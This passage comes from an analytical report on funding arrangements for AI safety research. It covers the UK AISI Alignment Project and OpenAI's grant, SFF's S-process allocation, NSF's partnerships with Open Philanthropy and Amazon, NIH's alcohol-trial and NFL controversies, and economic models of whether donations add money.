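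OpenAI said that its $7.5 million did not create a new selection process or "influence the existing process", and that the money would increase the number of already vetted projects that could be funded. The timing supports this, since AISI had published its research agenda the previous August and closed applications in September, five months before OpenAI announced the grant.

The statement still leaves some room for influence. The coalition's rules allow each funder to score applications, and OpenAI has not named the projects its money supports. Renaissance Philanthropy, which joined the coalition at the same time, is helping to administer the grant, but OpenAI does not specify whether Renaissance only handles payments or also influences the grant's terms. An administrator that paid researchers without first reporting their findings to OpenAI would be a useful safeguard.

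AISI has its own reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it depends on them for access to their models. The project's site lists priority access to top models as an advantage of working at AISI. AISI would have to consider the risk to that access if a proposal threatened to embarrass a developer. There is no evidence that it has rejected a proposal for that reason, but excluding the sponsor from the panel would not remove the risk, because the whole institute benefits from the access.

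### The second round

In February 2026, the government announced that a second round would open that summer. A March copy of UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan. By 13 August, the notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* had changed to say that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason. Its site now describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round, so a second would have needed new money. AISI may have lacked the funds, or it may equally have decided that a different kind of grant would work better.

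The project also lost some of the people who had run it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving "for family reasons" to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. He did not mention the second round, but he called AISI his favourite job so far, wrote that friction within government had decreased in many ways, and planned to remain an adviser.

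The new organisation, first called Sequent, is now called Resolution. Its founders included Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI, along with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Other members of AISI's alignment team also joined. In its launch announcement, Sequent credits that team with running the Alignment Project.

Neither AISI nor Irving has said that AISI dropped the round because it no longer had the staff. The departures create a practical problem for existing grantees, because any team whose sponsor left would need a new one for its monthly calls, and some projects could last until 2028.

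### Resolution and its single funder

The founders said they moved mainly because of the kind of research they wanted to do. They hoped to use AI to automate much of the work on alignment theory, and this automation would need engineers and a great deal of computing power. They also expected that a large organisation could raise money more easily than several small ones and could afford the security that developers might require before sharing their newest models.

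Resolution's founders also wanted independence. They thought that safety teams inside AI companies had settled on too few approaches, and they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proved harder than hoped. OpenAI makes a similar argument for funding outsiders, who can explore ideas that do not fit a company's plans, but Resolution began without a developer's money.

Coefficient Giving supplied all of Resolution's initial funding. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million as outright funding and $52 million as dependent on hiring and how much computing the organisation needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project announced its grantees almost seven months after opening its call.

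Those periods cover different tasks. Coefficient judged one organisation whose leaders were well known in the field, while AISI compared more than 800 proposals and funded teams, some of them new to AI safety, in eight countries. A single donor using Coefficient's method could have found a Yale economist with an untested idea about AI only if somebody had already recommended the economist. But a coalition with £27 million and an open call would have struggled to fund one organisation on the scale that Coefficient did.

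The grant also makes Resolution more dependent on one funder than most of the Alignment Project's grantees probably are on any member of the coalition. If Coefficient changes its priorities, Resolution has no second funder. Its founders plan to seek money from several sources once they have results.

More money does not immediately produce more researchers, and the founders acknowledged that their hiring might worsen the shortage of experienced people elsewhere. AISI has already lost several experienced people to them. Resolution will set aside a small part of the $108 million for outside alignment research and shared services the field depends on. Some of the people who selected grantees for the Alignment Project may therefore select grantees again, this time with one donor's money.

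## Joint calls and donor-run pools with other rules for sharing decisions

In the Alignment Project, one AISI team wrote the agenda and picked the shortlist. The funders behind the June 2026 call on multi-agent safety seem to have kept more of these decisions for themselves. Private donors have tried other arrangements, including one in which an algorithm divides the money.

### The call on multi-agent safety

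Five organisations launched the call on 11 June 2026: the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems), Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. They offered up to $10 million in total. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious work, over one or two years.

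The research is about AI agents that act for different people or companies and interact online. For example, pricing agents from rival shops might learn to collude even if each had passed its own safety tests.

Schmidt Sciences runs the call's operations but does not choose the projects alone. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the "parties jointly supporting this funding call" consider the applications, and whichever of them funds a project may attach its own conditions. This makes it a joint call. No rule explicitly allows or forbids one funder to support a project that another opposes.

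Only Schmidt Sciences has published its terms in any detail. It limits overheads to 10% of the award and normally lets researchers keep the rights to their work. It funds long projects through successive one-year gifts, and the later ones "are not assured", so a two-year project could face a renewal decision halfway through. Applicants could not know which funder would choose them, so a cautious university would have budgeted for the 10% limit from the start.

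The call lists seven general criteria but no outside reviewers or conflict-of-interest rules. Google DeepMind's staff can presumably judge proposals to test Google's own agents, or proposals from academics whose work competes with theirs. Schmidt Sciences is a funder, and its co-founder once ran Google, so it is a less clearly neutral administrator than the Meridian Institute was for the AI Safety Fund. The separate budgets are probably the best protection for a proposal that is awkward for Google, since ARIA or Schmidt Sciences could pay for a study that Google turned down.

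### Three papers and one agenda

The funders say that three of their own recent papers inspired the call. Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from a network of specialised systems instead of a single model. ARIA's "Scaling Trust" proposes infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without a middleman. The Cooperative AI Foundation's "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes failures such as collusion and conflict.

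Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the full agenda, which clearly reflects all three interests. It has sections on how groups of agents behave, the infrastructure they use and ways to oversee them, as well as one on the realistic test environments that the rest of the research needs. The funders seem to have agreed by including all their interests, so none of them had to give up a favourite topic. That avoids lowest-common-denominator drift when choosing topics, but it also spreads $10 million over a wide range of research.

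Google's influence is hard to separate from ordinary scientific judgement. The agenda calls for strengthening existing infrastructure, such as A2A, the agent communication protocol Google introduced in 2025. It discourages replacing established systems because they are hard to dislodge once widely used. This is reasonable, and the agenda also criticises the new protocols for putting usefulness ahead of security. Still, a researcher who thinks A2A should be replaced would get little encouragement. The agenda also excludes work on unequal access to agents and on the concentration of power, which it calls a distinct agenda. A coalition without a large technology company might also have excluded these topics, but it would have had less to gain from excluding them.

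One criterion, "philanthropic fit", is whether a market failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. This is a useful test of each project's additionality, since it should screen out research that Google would do anyway, but it does not show whether the $10 million is new money. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) links the call to programmes that Schmidt Sciences and ARIA already run, and these two funders' shares may come out of those programmes' budgets. The funders have not published how much each is contributing.

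Applications closed in August. The funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026 but do not appear to have done so by early December. A list of winners that showed who paid for each project would let readers see whether Google supported any research that might embarrass it.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations, while donors keep their money until they decide what to fund. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of its main rounds in 2024 and 2025, and Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026.

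SFF's method is called the S-process, where S stands for "simulation". A round takes six to eight months. Applicants usually need an early "speculation grant" to enter, and Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve these grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders then agree on four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders.

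Recommenders must at least skim every eligible application. For each project, they enter a curve showing how much another dollar would be worth, given how much the project already has. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the funders value letting each person direct another dollar. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns, and on each turn it gives a small amount to the project where that recommender values the next dollar most.

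Next, the recommenders discuss the results, voting on which disagreements to discuss first. They revise their curves and the algorithm runs again. Their inputs become final when the last meeting ends, but the funders can still change the amounts or refuse to pay afterward.

In a simplified example, one funder has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, rate three projects. The numbers are the points they assign to each project's first, second and third $100,000.

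| Project | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a developer's model | 9, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| New benchmark | 6, 4, 3 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Summer school | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 2, 1 |

If the funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, they take turns allocating $100,000. Ana gives her first $100,000 to the test (9 points), and Ben gives his to the benchmark (7). Ana then gives another $100,000 to the test (5) rather than the benchmark (4), and Ben starts the summer school (6) rather than adding to the benchmark (5). The test gets $200,000, and the benchmark and summer school get $100,000 each.

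Ben thinks the test is worthless, but he can't block its funding. If both had to approve every grant, only the benchmark would get money. Averaging their ratings would give the benchmark $300,000, the test $100,000 and the summer school nothing.

The funder can change which projects get money without judging any of them. If it trusts Ana more and gives Ben only the second of the four turns, Ana spends the last turn on the benchmark and the summer school gets nothing.

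The example also shows how a recommender could gain by misstating their ratings. If the turns alternate and Ben pretends that the benchmark's first $100,000 is worth only 5 points to him, the algorithm gives his first turn to the summer school. Ana then starts the benchmark, and Ben adds to it. By his true ratings, he gets projects worth 18 points instead of 13. The discussions between runs make this harder to hide, and a funder who notices can trust Ben less.

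### What SFF's results show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, includes $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two of the twelve recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The company would have received nothing if every recommender had needed to consent.

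The 2025 round also allows a rough comparison with averaging, because SFF added a simulated recommender that directed $3.58 million using the average of all twelve people's ratings. FAR.AI received $676,000 from the simulated recommender and $243,000 from all the human recommenders combined. The simulated recommender gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which got $1.56 million from a group of three recommenders. The comparison is rough because a project that has already received a large sum has less use for more. But the results suggest that averaging, compared with taking turns, favours organisations that many people quite like over those with a few strong supporters.

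Those three recommenders belonged to the Freedom Track, which looks especially for projects that protect people from concentrated power. SFF expected the group to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million. Three others on the Fairness Track had the same expected range and directed $1.8 million. SFF's announcement doesn't explain the difference. Tallinn's weights could have produced it, and if so, they affected the totals more than the planned budgets did.

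Donors can share evaluations without agreeing on the grants. In the second half of 2023, Tallinn's partner was the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies), which paid about $1.5 million to just four organisations (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In the 2026 main round, Tallinn alone funded about 45 of the roughly 115 grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists. Even when he and Moskovitz funded the same organisation, the amounts could differ widely. Dovetail got $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz, while Oath Technologies got $2.7 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz.

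Conflicts of interest cause less disruption here than in a committee that votes. In past rounds, recommenders declared their conflicts at the first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not direct money to it, though the other recommenders still could. The process does much less to make grantees independent of the donors. Tallinn can refuse any recommendation or give more than it suggests. In 2023, he gave a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1 million, although the process had recommended $223,000.

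SFF has also tried to attract money from other donors. Of the $34.33 million it recommended in 2025, about $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. Grantees could choose the matching rate, and some chose to raise $4 for every $1 from Tallinn. In return, the algorithm improved their ratings. These pledges give outside donors a reason to contribute, although some might have given the same amount anyway.

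### A pool run by one manager

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a fully pooled fund, but no committee of donors chooses its grants. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, started it in September 2023 and runs it. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. It aims to act quickly on opportunities in technical research, model testing and policy.

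In an unfinished profile marked as out of date, Manifold Markets (2025) described the fund's donors as people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. It also noted that the fund had no application process. Zhang approached promising projects, or they approached him.

This arrangement is fast, and a project needs to convince only one person. But researchers Zhang has never heard of are at a disadvantage, and no second decision-maker can catch Zhang's mistakes or question his conflicts of interest. Donors who dislike his choices can stop giving, though he may have already spent their money.

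Zhang's other roles also show how closely connected these funders are. Schmidt Sciences' team profile, *JueYan Zhang*, lists him as the fund's manager and one of the people who approve SFF's speculation grants. His fund and Schmidt Sciences are separate partners in the Alignment Project.

### Pooled and aligned grants at Humanity AI

Humanity AI is a much larger coalition, but little of its work is safety research. Ten American foundations started it, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Packard (which also supported the AI Safety Fund). Together they promised $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as education, labour, democracy and the arts.

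Only part of that money goes into a pooled fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, holds the fund and employs its staff (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The foundations also make "aligned" grants from their own budgets. Omidyar Network, another founder, said these grants would begin in autumn 2025. Each foundation can therefore follow the shared themes while keeping control of most of its spending.

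The first pooled grants came to a little over $18 million, including support for 12 organisations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. That is less than 4% of the $500 million. The pool may grow a lot over five years, but the headline figure is a poor guide to how much the foundations will spend together. The figure also makes additionality harder to judge, because a foundation could count a grant as aligned even if it would have made the grant anyway.

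In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects. Among projects that depend on AI models, the call gives priority to those that use open models, which anyone can download. A coalition that included OpenAI or Anthropic might have struggled to agree on that rule.

### Who can refuse a project

The table compares these arrangements with the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Some entries are partly inferred because few of the funders have published complete voting rules.

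| Arrangement | Who sets the topics | Who selects projects | Can a funder refuse a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | The administrator, with advice from the companies | Apparently the administrator | No published rule |
| Alignment Project | AISI | AISI, though partners may score applications themselves | Apparently, for its own money |
| Multi-agent safety call | The funders together | The funders | Apparently, for its own money |
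| S-process | The funders give priorities, which recommenders may depart from | Recommenders, weighted by the funders | Yes, for its own money |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | The manager | The manager | No published veto, but donors can stop giving |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund | The foundations together | Unclear | Unclear |
| Humanity AI, aligned grants | Each foundation, within the shared themes | Each foundation | Yes |

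## Private money passed through government research agencies

A government institute leads the Alignment Project, but partners can pay grantees under their own contracts. A donor can also give money to a public agency, which reviews proposals and makes grants much as it does with taxpayers' money. American agencies have done this for years, including for AI safety, and two of their partnerships with industry went badly enough to prompt official inquiries.

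### How an agency can accept a donation

American officials who receive money for the government must normally pay it into the Treasury, and Congress decides how to spend it. An agency can keep a donation only if a law gives it that power. The founding law of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, lets it use donated money if the donor attaches no restriction beyond NSF's general purposes. A donor who wants to fund a particular topic therefore seems to need NSF to adopt that topic first.

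The agency and the donor usually set out their roles in a memorandum of understanding, which covers who pays, who decides and what the donor may see. A company can also take part without making a donation. In that case, the agency runs one competition, and then the agency and the company each sign a separate agreement with the winners.

Private money can also reach a government agency through a separate charity. Congress created the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health to raise private money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH staff propose a project, a joint steering committee reviews it, and the foundation deals with the donors. This arrangement is meant to keep the scientists who plan the research separate from the donors.

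British government departments can accept gifts and sponsorship, where the sponsor gets publicity or another benefit in return. Treasury rules tell departments to keep a record of gifts, and long-standing Cabinet Office guidance asks them to disclose sponsorship worth more than £5,000 in their annual reports. These rules do not determine who chooses the research that the money funds.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

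In February 2023, NSF opened a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. NSF presumably supplied most of the rest.

NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) under its own name, with four of its programme directors as contacts, but did not say who wrote it. Parts of the call reflect the donors' interests. It invites research on "reverse-engineering" the internal logic of models, and its examples of failure include systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to how alignment researchers describe their main worry. Other parts look more like traditional safety engineering. Every proposal had to define safety precisely and explain how the team would show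 that its system met the definition. Larger projects also had to include experiments on an actual system.

NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. It usually has three to ten outside experts review each proposal, after checking them for conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could "only observe", though they had access to the proposals, the reviews without reviewers' names, and later the grantees' progress reports. NSF also barred their employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, which is a clearer rule than AISI published for its advisers.

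NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total, or about $1 million each. Judging by the published summaries, six of them concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. One, at the University of Virginia, searches for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail. Only two projects, led by Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, are mainly about AI that generates text or other content. None of the summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model.

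Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, so it probably would not have chosen this mix on its own. The call's emphasis on guarantees suited researchers in robotics and control, who already had mathematical methods for proving that a machine stays within safe limits. Some of this work may carry over to language models, particularly methods for detecting when a system faces unfamiliar data. But a guarantee for a power grid's controller is unlikely to help much with a model that hides its aims.

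NSF planned for the programme to run for two years, with a second deadline in January 2024 and about $9 million left after the first awards. It has since archived the programme's page, and there is no sign of a third call. The two sides did not turn the programme into a permanent source of money for the field, though this does not show that either was unhappy with it.

### NSF and Amazon

NSF's earlier partnership with Amazon gave the company a smaller role in the review but more rights over the research. According to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. The first call for proposals (NSF, 2019) had a budget of $7.6 million for six to nine grants of $750,000 to $1.25 million each.

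| | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Could choose the winners | No | No |
| Could watch the review and see proposals | Yes | No |
| How they paid researchers | Through NSF | Through their own agreements |
| Reports from grantees | Copies of the reports to NSF | Separate reports, if Amazon required them |
| Licence to use inventions | None in the call | Free, worldwide and transferable to others through sublicences |

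Amazon's researchers could advise a project only with the grantee's consent, and grantees did not have to follow the advice. NSF also told grantees not to give Amazon confidential information. These rules protected researchers from pressure to reach a particular result. But Amazon managed its agreements "at its own discretion", so a researcher who criticised the company still had to deal with it directly as a funder.

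The software terms also suited Amazon. Grantees had to publish their code under permissive licences, which let companies use it in products without publishing the products' own code. NSF ruled out licences that require companies to share modified versions on the same terms, except by agreement with Amazon. Anyone, including Amazon's competitors, could benefit from the permissive terms, so they were hardly a private subsidy, but academics writing their own rules might have chosen differently.

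Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the partnership in the journal *Nature*. In an extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he argued that companies' input is essential but that they should not keep the power "to frame research" on how their systems affect society. He wanted governments to fund independent research and make companies share data with publicly funded researchers.

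In its reply, reproduced in AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), NSF stressed that Amazon would not select proposals and that the results would be open. NSF also argued that partnerships bring practical problems and expertise to universities. It did not mention Amazon's licence to inventions or its separate agreements with grantees.

The reply answers a charge of favouritism better than it answers Benkler's concern about how the research is framed, which happens before anyone submits a proposal. The call sought AI systems that would be "readily accepted", and it required computational innovation and a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. A sociologist who wanted to study whether employers should use automated hiring at all would have struggled to meet these terms, however fair the reviewers were. NSF might have written the same call without Amazon, since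 it came largely from the agency's computing directorate. But a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in treating fairness as a technical problem to be solved so that AI is more widely accepted.

The programme continued despite the criticism. NSF (2021) issued a third version of the call with smaller grants, citing expected demand and available funding. It chose 13 projects, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website. Outsiders will have trouble finding out how much Amazon paid because the budgets in NSF's list of awards leave out the company's share, according to the agency's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

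### The alcohol trial

NSF's rules mostly cover what happens after a call opens. At NIH, a study of moderate drinking went wrong much earlier.

The trial was supposed to compare the effects of one alcoholic drink a day and none on heart disease and diabetes. It would have cost about $100 million, around two-thirds of it from the alcohol industry. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of NIH, ran the programme, and five alcohol manufacturers gave their money through the Foundation for the NIH. The trial aimed for 7,800 participants. It began enrolling them in February 2018 and had 105 when it was suspended that May, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2018).

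NIH's director, Francis Collins, had asked for two reviews after concerns inside NIH and reports in the press. A working group of his advisory committee found that senior staff at the alcohol institute had exchanged frequent emails with industry representatives and selected scientists. According to MDedge, these exchanges took place before the foundation became involved and before the institute wrote its call for proposals. The working group also said that the staff hid key facts from colleagues and the foundation, in a passage quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

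The institute held a competition, but two or three scientists who later led the trial had helped shape the call while staff were writing it. The institute had also not presented the planned call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where other scientists could have objected. The working group also worried that the design might miss the harms of drinking, which would have made a favourable result less convincing and more useful to the donors.

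NIH accepted the working group's advice to end the trial. In its official response (2018), NIH reported no problem with the memorandum of understanding that covered the foundation's role. The failure was that staff broke the rules against seeking industry money and helping a favoured applicant. After that, the foundation could not keep the two sides apart, because they had already met and it did not know what they had discussed.

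NIH's remedies therefore concentrate on the period before a partnership begins. Staff must now describe their emails, calls and meetings with possible donors when they propose a project. NIH also decided that:

- outside scientists should not help write calls for proposals;
- advisory councils should discuss planned calls in public;
- NIH should make the final decisions on trial design and data analysis;
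- a central record should show when an institute turns down a partner for reasons such as reputation, so that the partner cannot quietly try another institute.

Collins also promised to look at other ties with industry, including "subtle examples of cozy relationships" (Begley and Joseph, 2018, *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report*). NIH had been stricter with drug companies, turning down their money in April 2018, as Collins told Congress in testimony described in Alcohol Justice's *Corrupt Alcohol Industry-Funded NIAAA Healthy Drinking Trial Suspended*.

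AISI could not simply copy a ban on early contact, because it needs developers' models and technical help. NIH faces a similar problem with companies that supply drugs for its trials. Recording contacts is more practical, especially when the same officials negotiate access to a company's models and ask it for research money.

### The football league's money

The National Football League (NFL) had promised NIH $30 million for research, also through the Foundation for the NIH. NIH then chose a study of brain injury led by a researcher who had criticised the league. An investigation by Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded that the NFL had improperly tried to influence the choice of grantee.

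The investigators concluded that NIH had protected the integrity of the peer review, and NIH paid for the study from its own budget. But they found that the foundation had not properly done its job as an intermediary, which should have included keeping the league's objections away from the people making the grant.

Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the agreement clearly barred the league from weighing in on grant selection. *House report*, an article on the NFL's website, includes his statement and the league's rejection of the allegations. One party's staff conducted the investigation, so it has less authority than a bipartisan inquiry or NIH's own review of the alcohol trial. But NIH had to pay for the study itself, which shows that even when review is fair, a donor can make a grant difficult by withholding money it has promised.

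An agency can protect itself by collecting the whole donation before it opens a call, or by keeping enough public money in reserve to replace it. Reserving public money to cover Amazon's full commitment would have required NSF to set aside up to another $10 million, making the partnership much less useful to it.

### What donors gain and give up

An agency's main attraction for a private donor is its reviewers. People who can judge AI safety proposals are scarce, and NSF can call on experts across computer science and engineering without the donor having to hire them. NSF also reaches scientists who might never apply to an AI safety charity. The first 11 projects of the safety programme involved 15 universities and research institutes. NSF required grantees to meet every year, which helps separate projects develop into a field.

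An agency's support can also make a subject more respectable. When NSF announced the safety grants, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the programme "sends a clear message to the AI research community". A young professor deciding whether to work on AI safety may prefer an NSF grant to the same amount from a foundation, because universities already know how to value NSF grants. This benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for this programme.

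NSF gave applicants 88 days to write their first proposals and aimed to decide within six months of the deadline, or about nine months in all. That is much slower than Coefficient was with Resolution but faster than the AI Safety Fund's open calls, even though the fund had far fewer grants to manage than NSF does.

Public funding can also fall short, or be withdrawn from existing grants after a change of government. NSF made both years of the safety programme subject to the availability of funds, and in 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand grants that no longer matched the Trump administration's priorities. A donor's money might survive such cuts, but a project that depends on both the donor and the agency could still lose most of its budget.

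The donor also gives up much of its control over the direction of the research. This is useful when the donor has a conflict of interest, but a drawback when it has better judgement than the agency. Open Philanthropy had no AI products to protect, and it probably knew more about alignment research than most NSF panels. By leaving selection to NSF, it got a wider group of researchers but few projects on the systems it was most worried about. It also had to accept NSF's eligibility rules, which limited the call to American universities and nonprofits.

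This makes the agency route better suited to building a broad field than to answering a narrow, urgent question. A donor that wanted both could have asked NSF to reserve part of the donation for alignment in the original call and let reviewers choose projects within each part. NSF continues to work with outside funders on a larger scale through its network of AI research institutes, whose partners have included the Simons Foundation, Capital One and Intel.

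### The British biosecurity laboratory

Companies would provide a much larger share of the money under the newest plan. On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

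Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are contributing in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will also collaborate, but the government has not put a value on their help.

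The £300 million is not a single research budget, because it includes model credits that the laboratory cannot use to pay salaries or buy equipment. The government has not explained how it valued the credits or when they expire. If serving the models costs OpenAI 40% of the price it charges customers, for example, a pledge of £100 million in credits costs the company £40 million. The credits are worth having if the scientists need that much computing. They also free up public money if the laboratory would otherwise have bought the same service, but credits it would never have paid for add much less than their face value.

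Credits are in effect earmarked, since each company's credits presumably buy only its own services. Scientists who build their methods around those models may find it hard to switch when the credits run out. As in the alcohol trial, donors supplied about two-thirds of the total, but the conflict here is milder because the laboratory's early work will focus on detection and medical countermeasures, not on whether its suppliers' products are safe. The conflict would be worse if its scientists found that one of those products made a biological attack easier, because the laboratory would depend on that product's supplier for its everyday tools.

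The government plans to run the laboratory as an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee from universities, industry and charities. It says it wants philanthropic money, which a nonprofit could raise more easily than a department can. The government has not yet named the committee's members or published the companies' agreements, and it did not explain in its announcement which gift or sponsorship rules apply.

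The questions NIH adopted for possible donations after the alcohol trial would be a reasonable test of those agreements. They cover the partner's mission, the size of the gift, any restrictions on its use and whether the partner expects something in return. The size and likely restrictions are already roughly known. Whether the partner expects something in return matters most here, because the same government tests both companies' models through AISI. Answering that question would require the government to publish what its officials discussed with the companies before the announcement.

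## Economic models of whether a contribution adds money

When a company pays £10 million into a safety fund, total spending on safety research can rise by £10 million, by less, or not at all, depending on how other funders respond. Economists usually start from a model of private giving to a shared good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian developed this model in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), building on an earlier result by Peter Warr.

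### The standard model

A donor has wealth w and divides it between its own uses, x, and a gift, g, to something many people value, such as safety research. The other donors give H in total, so the research receives G = g + H. The donor cares about x and G but not about who paid for the research. Its budget is x + g = w, and adding H to both sides gives:

x + G = w + H

The donor therefore behaves as if everyone else's gifts were part of its own budget. It picks the total it would like to see and pays the difference, though it can't take other donors' gifts back. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, write the choice of a donor who gives something as:

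G = q(w + H), so g = q(w + H) − H

The function q gives the donor's preferred total for a given amount of available money. Suppose two donors, A and B, have £100 million each, and each wants the research total to equal 40% of w + H. Each then gives £25 million. The table shows what happens when money moves between them and when an outsider contributes (all amounts in millions of pounds).

| Situation | A gives | B gives | Outsider gives | Research total |
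|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 of A's wealth moves to B | 15 | 35 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 of A's wealth moves to B | 0 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| An outsider adds 10 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 10 | 52.5 |

When £10 million moves from A to B, A cuts its gift by £10 million and B raises its gift by the same amount, so both still have £75 million for their own uses. Likewise, if a government taxes A £10 million and spends it on the research, A cuts its gift by £10 million and total funding for the research doesn't change.

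Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the proof of this result and stress that the money must move among people who already give, and that all of them must still be giving afterwards. A can lose up to £25 million, its original gift, before the result fails. If A loses £40 million, it stops giving and also has to cut spending on its own uses, so the total rises to £56 million. The result also requires each donor to take the others' gifts as fixed when it decides how much to give.

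Outside money is different because it makes the group richer. If A were the only donor, it would give £40 million. An outside gift of £10 million would lead A to cut its own gift to £34 million, so the research would gain £4 million. The gain falls to £2.5 million with two donors and about £0.6 million with ten, since each donor has a reason to cut. In this model, an outside gift adds as much to research funding as giving the £10 million to the existing donors and letting them decide how much to pass on.

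A frontier developer counts as an outsider only if its contribution doesn't come out of money it was already giving to the research.

### A company's £10 million, followed through

Suppose a large philanthropy wants alignment research to receive £100 million a year. Other funders supply £30 million, so it pays £70 million. A company that has never funded the field then puts £10 million into a pool for alignment research. The philanthropy might then cut its own giving by the full £10 million, by £6 million or not at all.

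| Philanthropy's cut | It now gives | Alignment total | Added to alignment | Added to all AI safety, if the freed money stays in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 64 | 104 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

A philanthropy that sticks to its target makes the full cut. One that behaves like the sole donor above cuts £6 million, because it treats the company's gift partly as a reason to aim higher. A philanthropy that has already committed its £70 million cuts nothing.

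If the freed money leaves AI safety, the field gains only what alignment gains, which is £10 million, £4 million or nothing. If the philanthropy instead moves it to tests of whether models can help make biological weapons, safety research gains the full £10 million in every row, although in the last row the whole gain goes to biosecurity. The company's name is on the alignment projects there, but its contribution in effect paid for the tests, which were the philanthropy's next choice. If the philanthropy thinks those tests are 70% as useful per pound as the alignment work, then by its standards the company's £10 million has added about as much value as £7 million of alignment work.

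Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this, because Coefficient Giving's safety spending has been growing so fast that a £10 million cut would appear, if at all, as slightly slower growth.

### Why displacement may be smaller

Many donors do care who paid. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, added the satisfaction of giving, or "warm glow", to the model. The donor now values its own gift, g, as well as x and G, so somebody else's gift is a poor substitute. In the notation of Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, the donor cuts its gift by 1 − q₁ − q₂ for each pound of outside money, where q₁ is the share of an extra pound of its own wealth that it would want added to the total, and q₂ is the effect of the warm glow. If q₁ is 0.4, q₂ is 0.1 and an outsider gives £10 million, the donor cuts its gift by £5 million, compared with £6 million without the warm glow.

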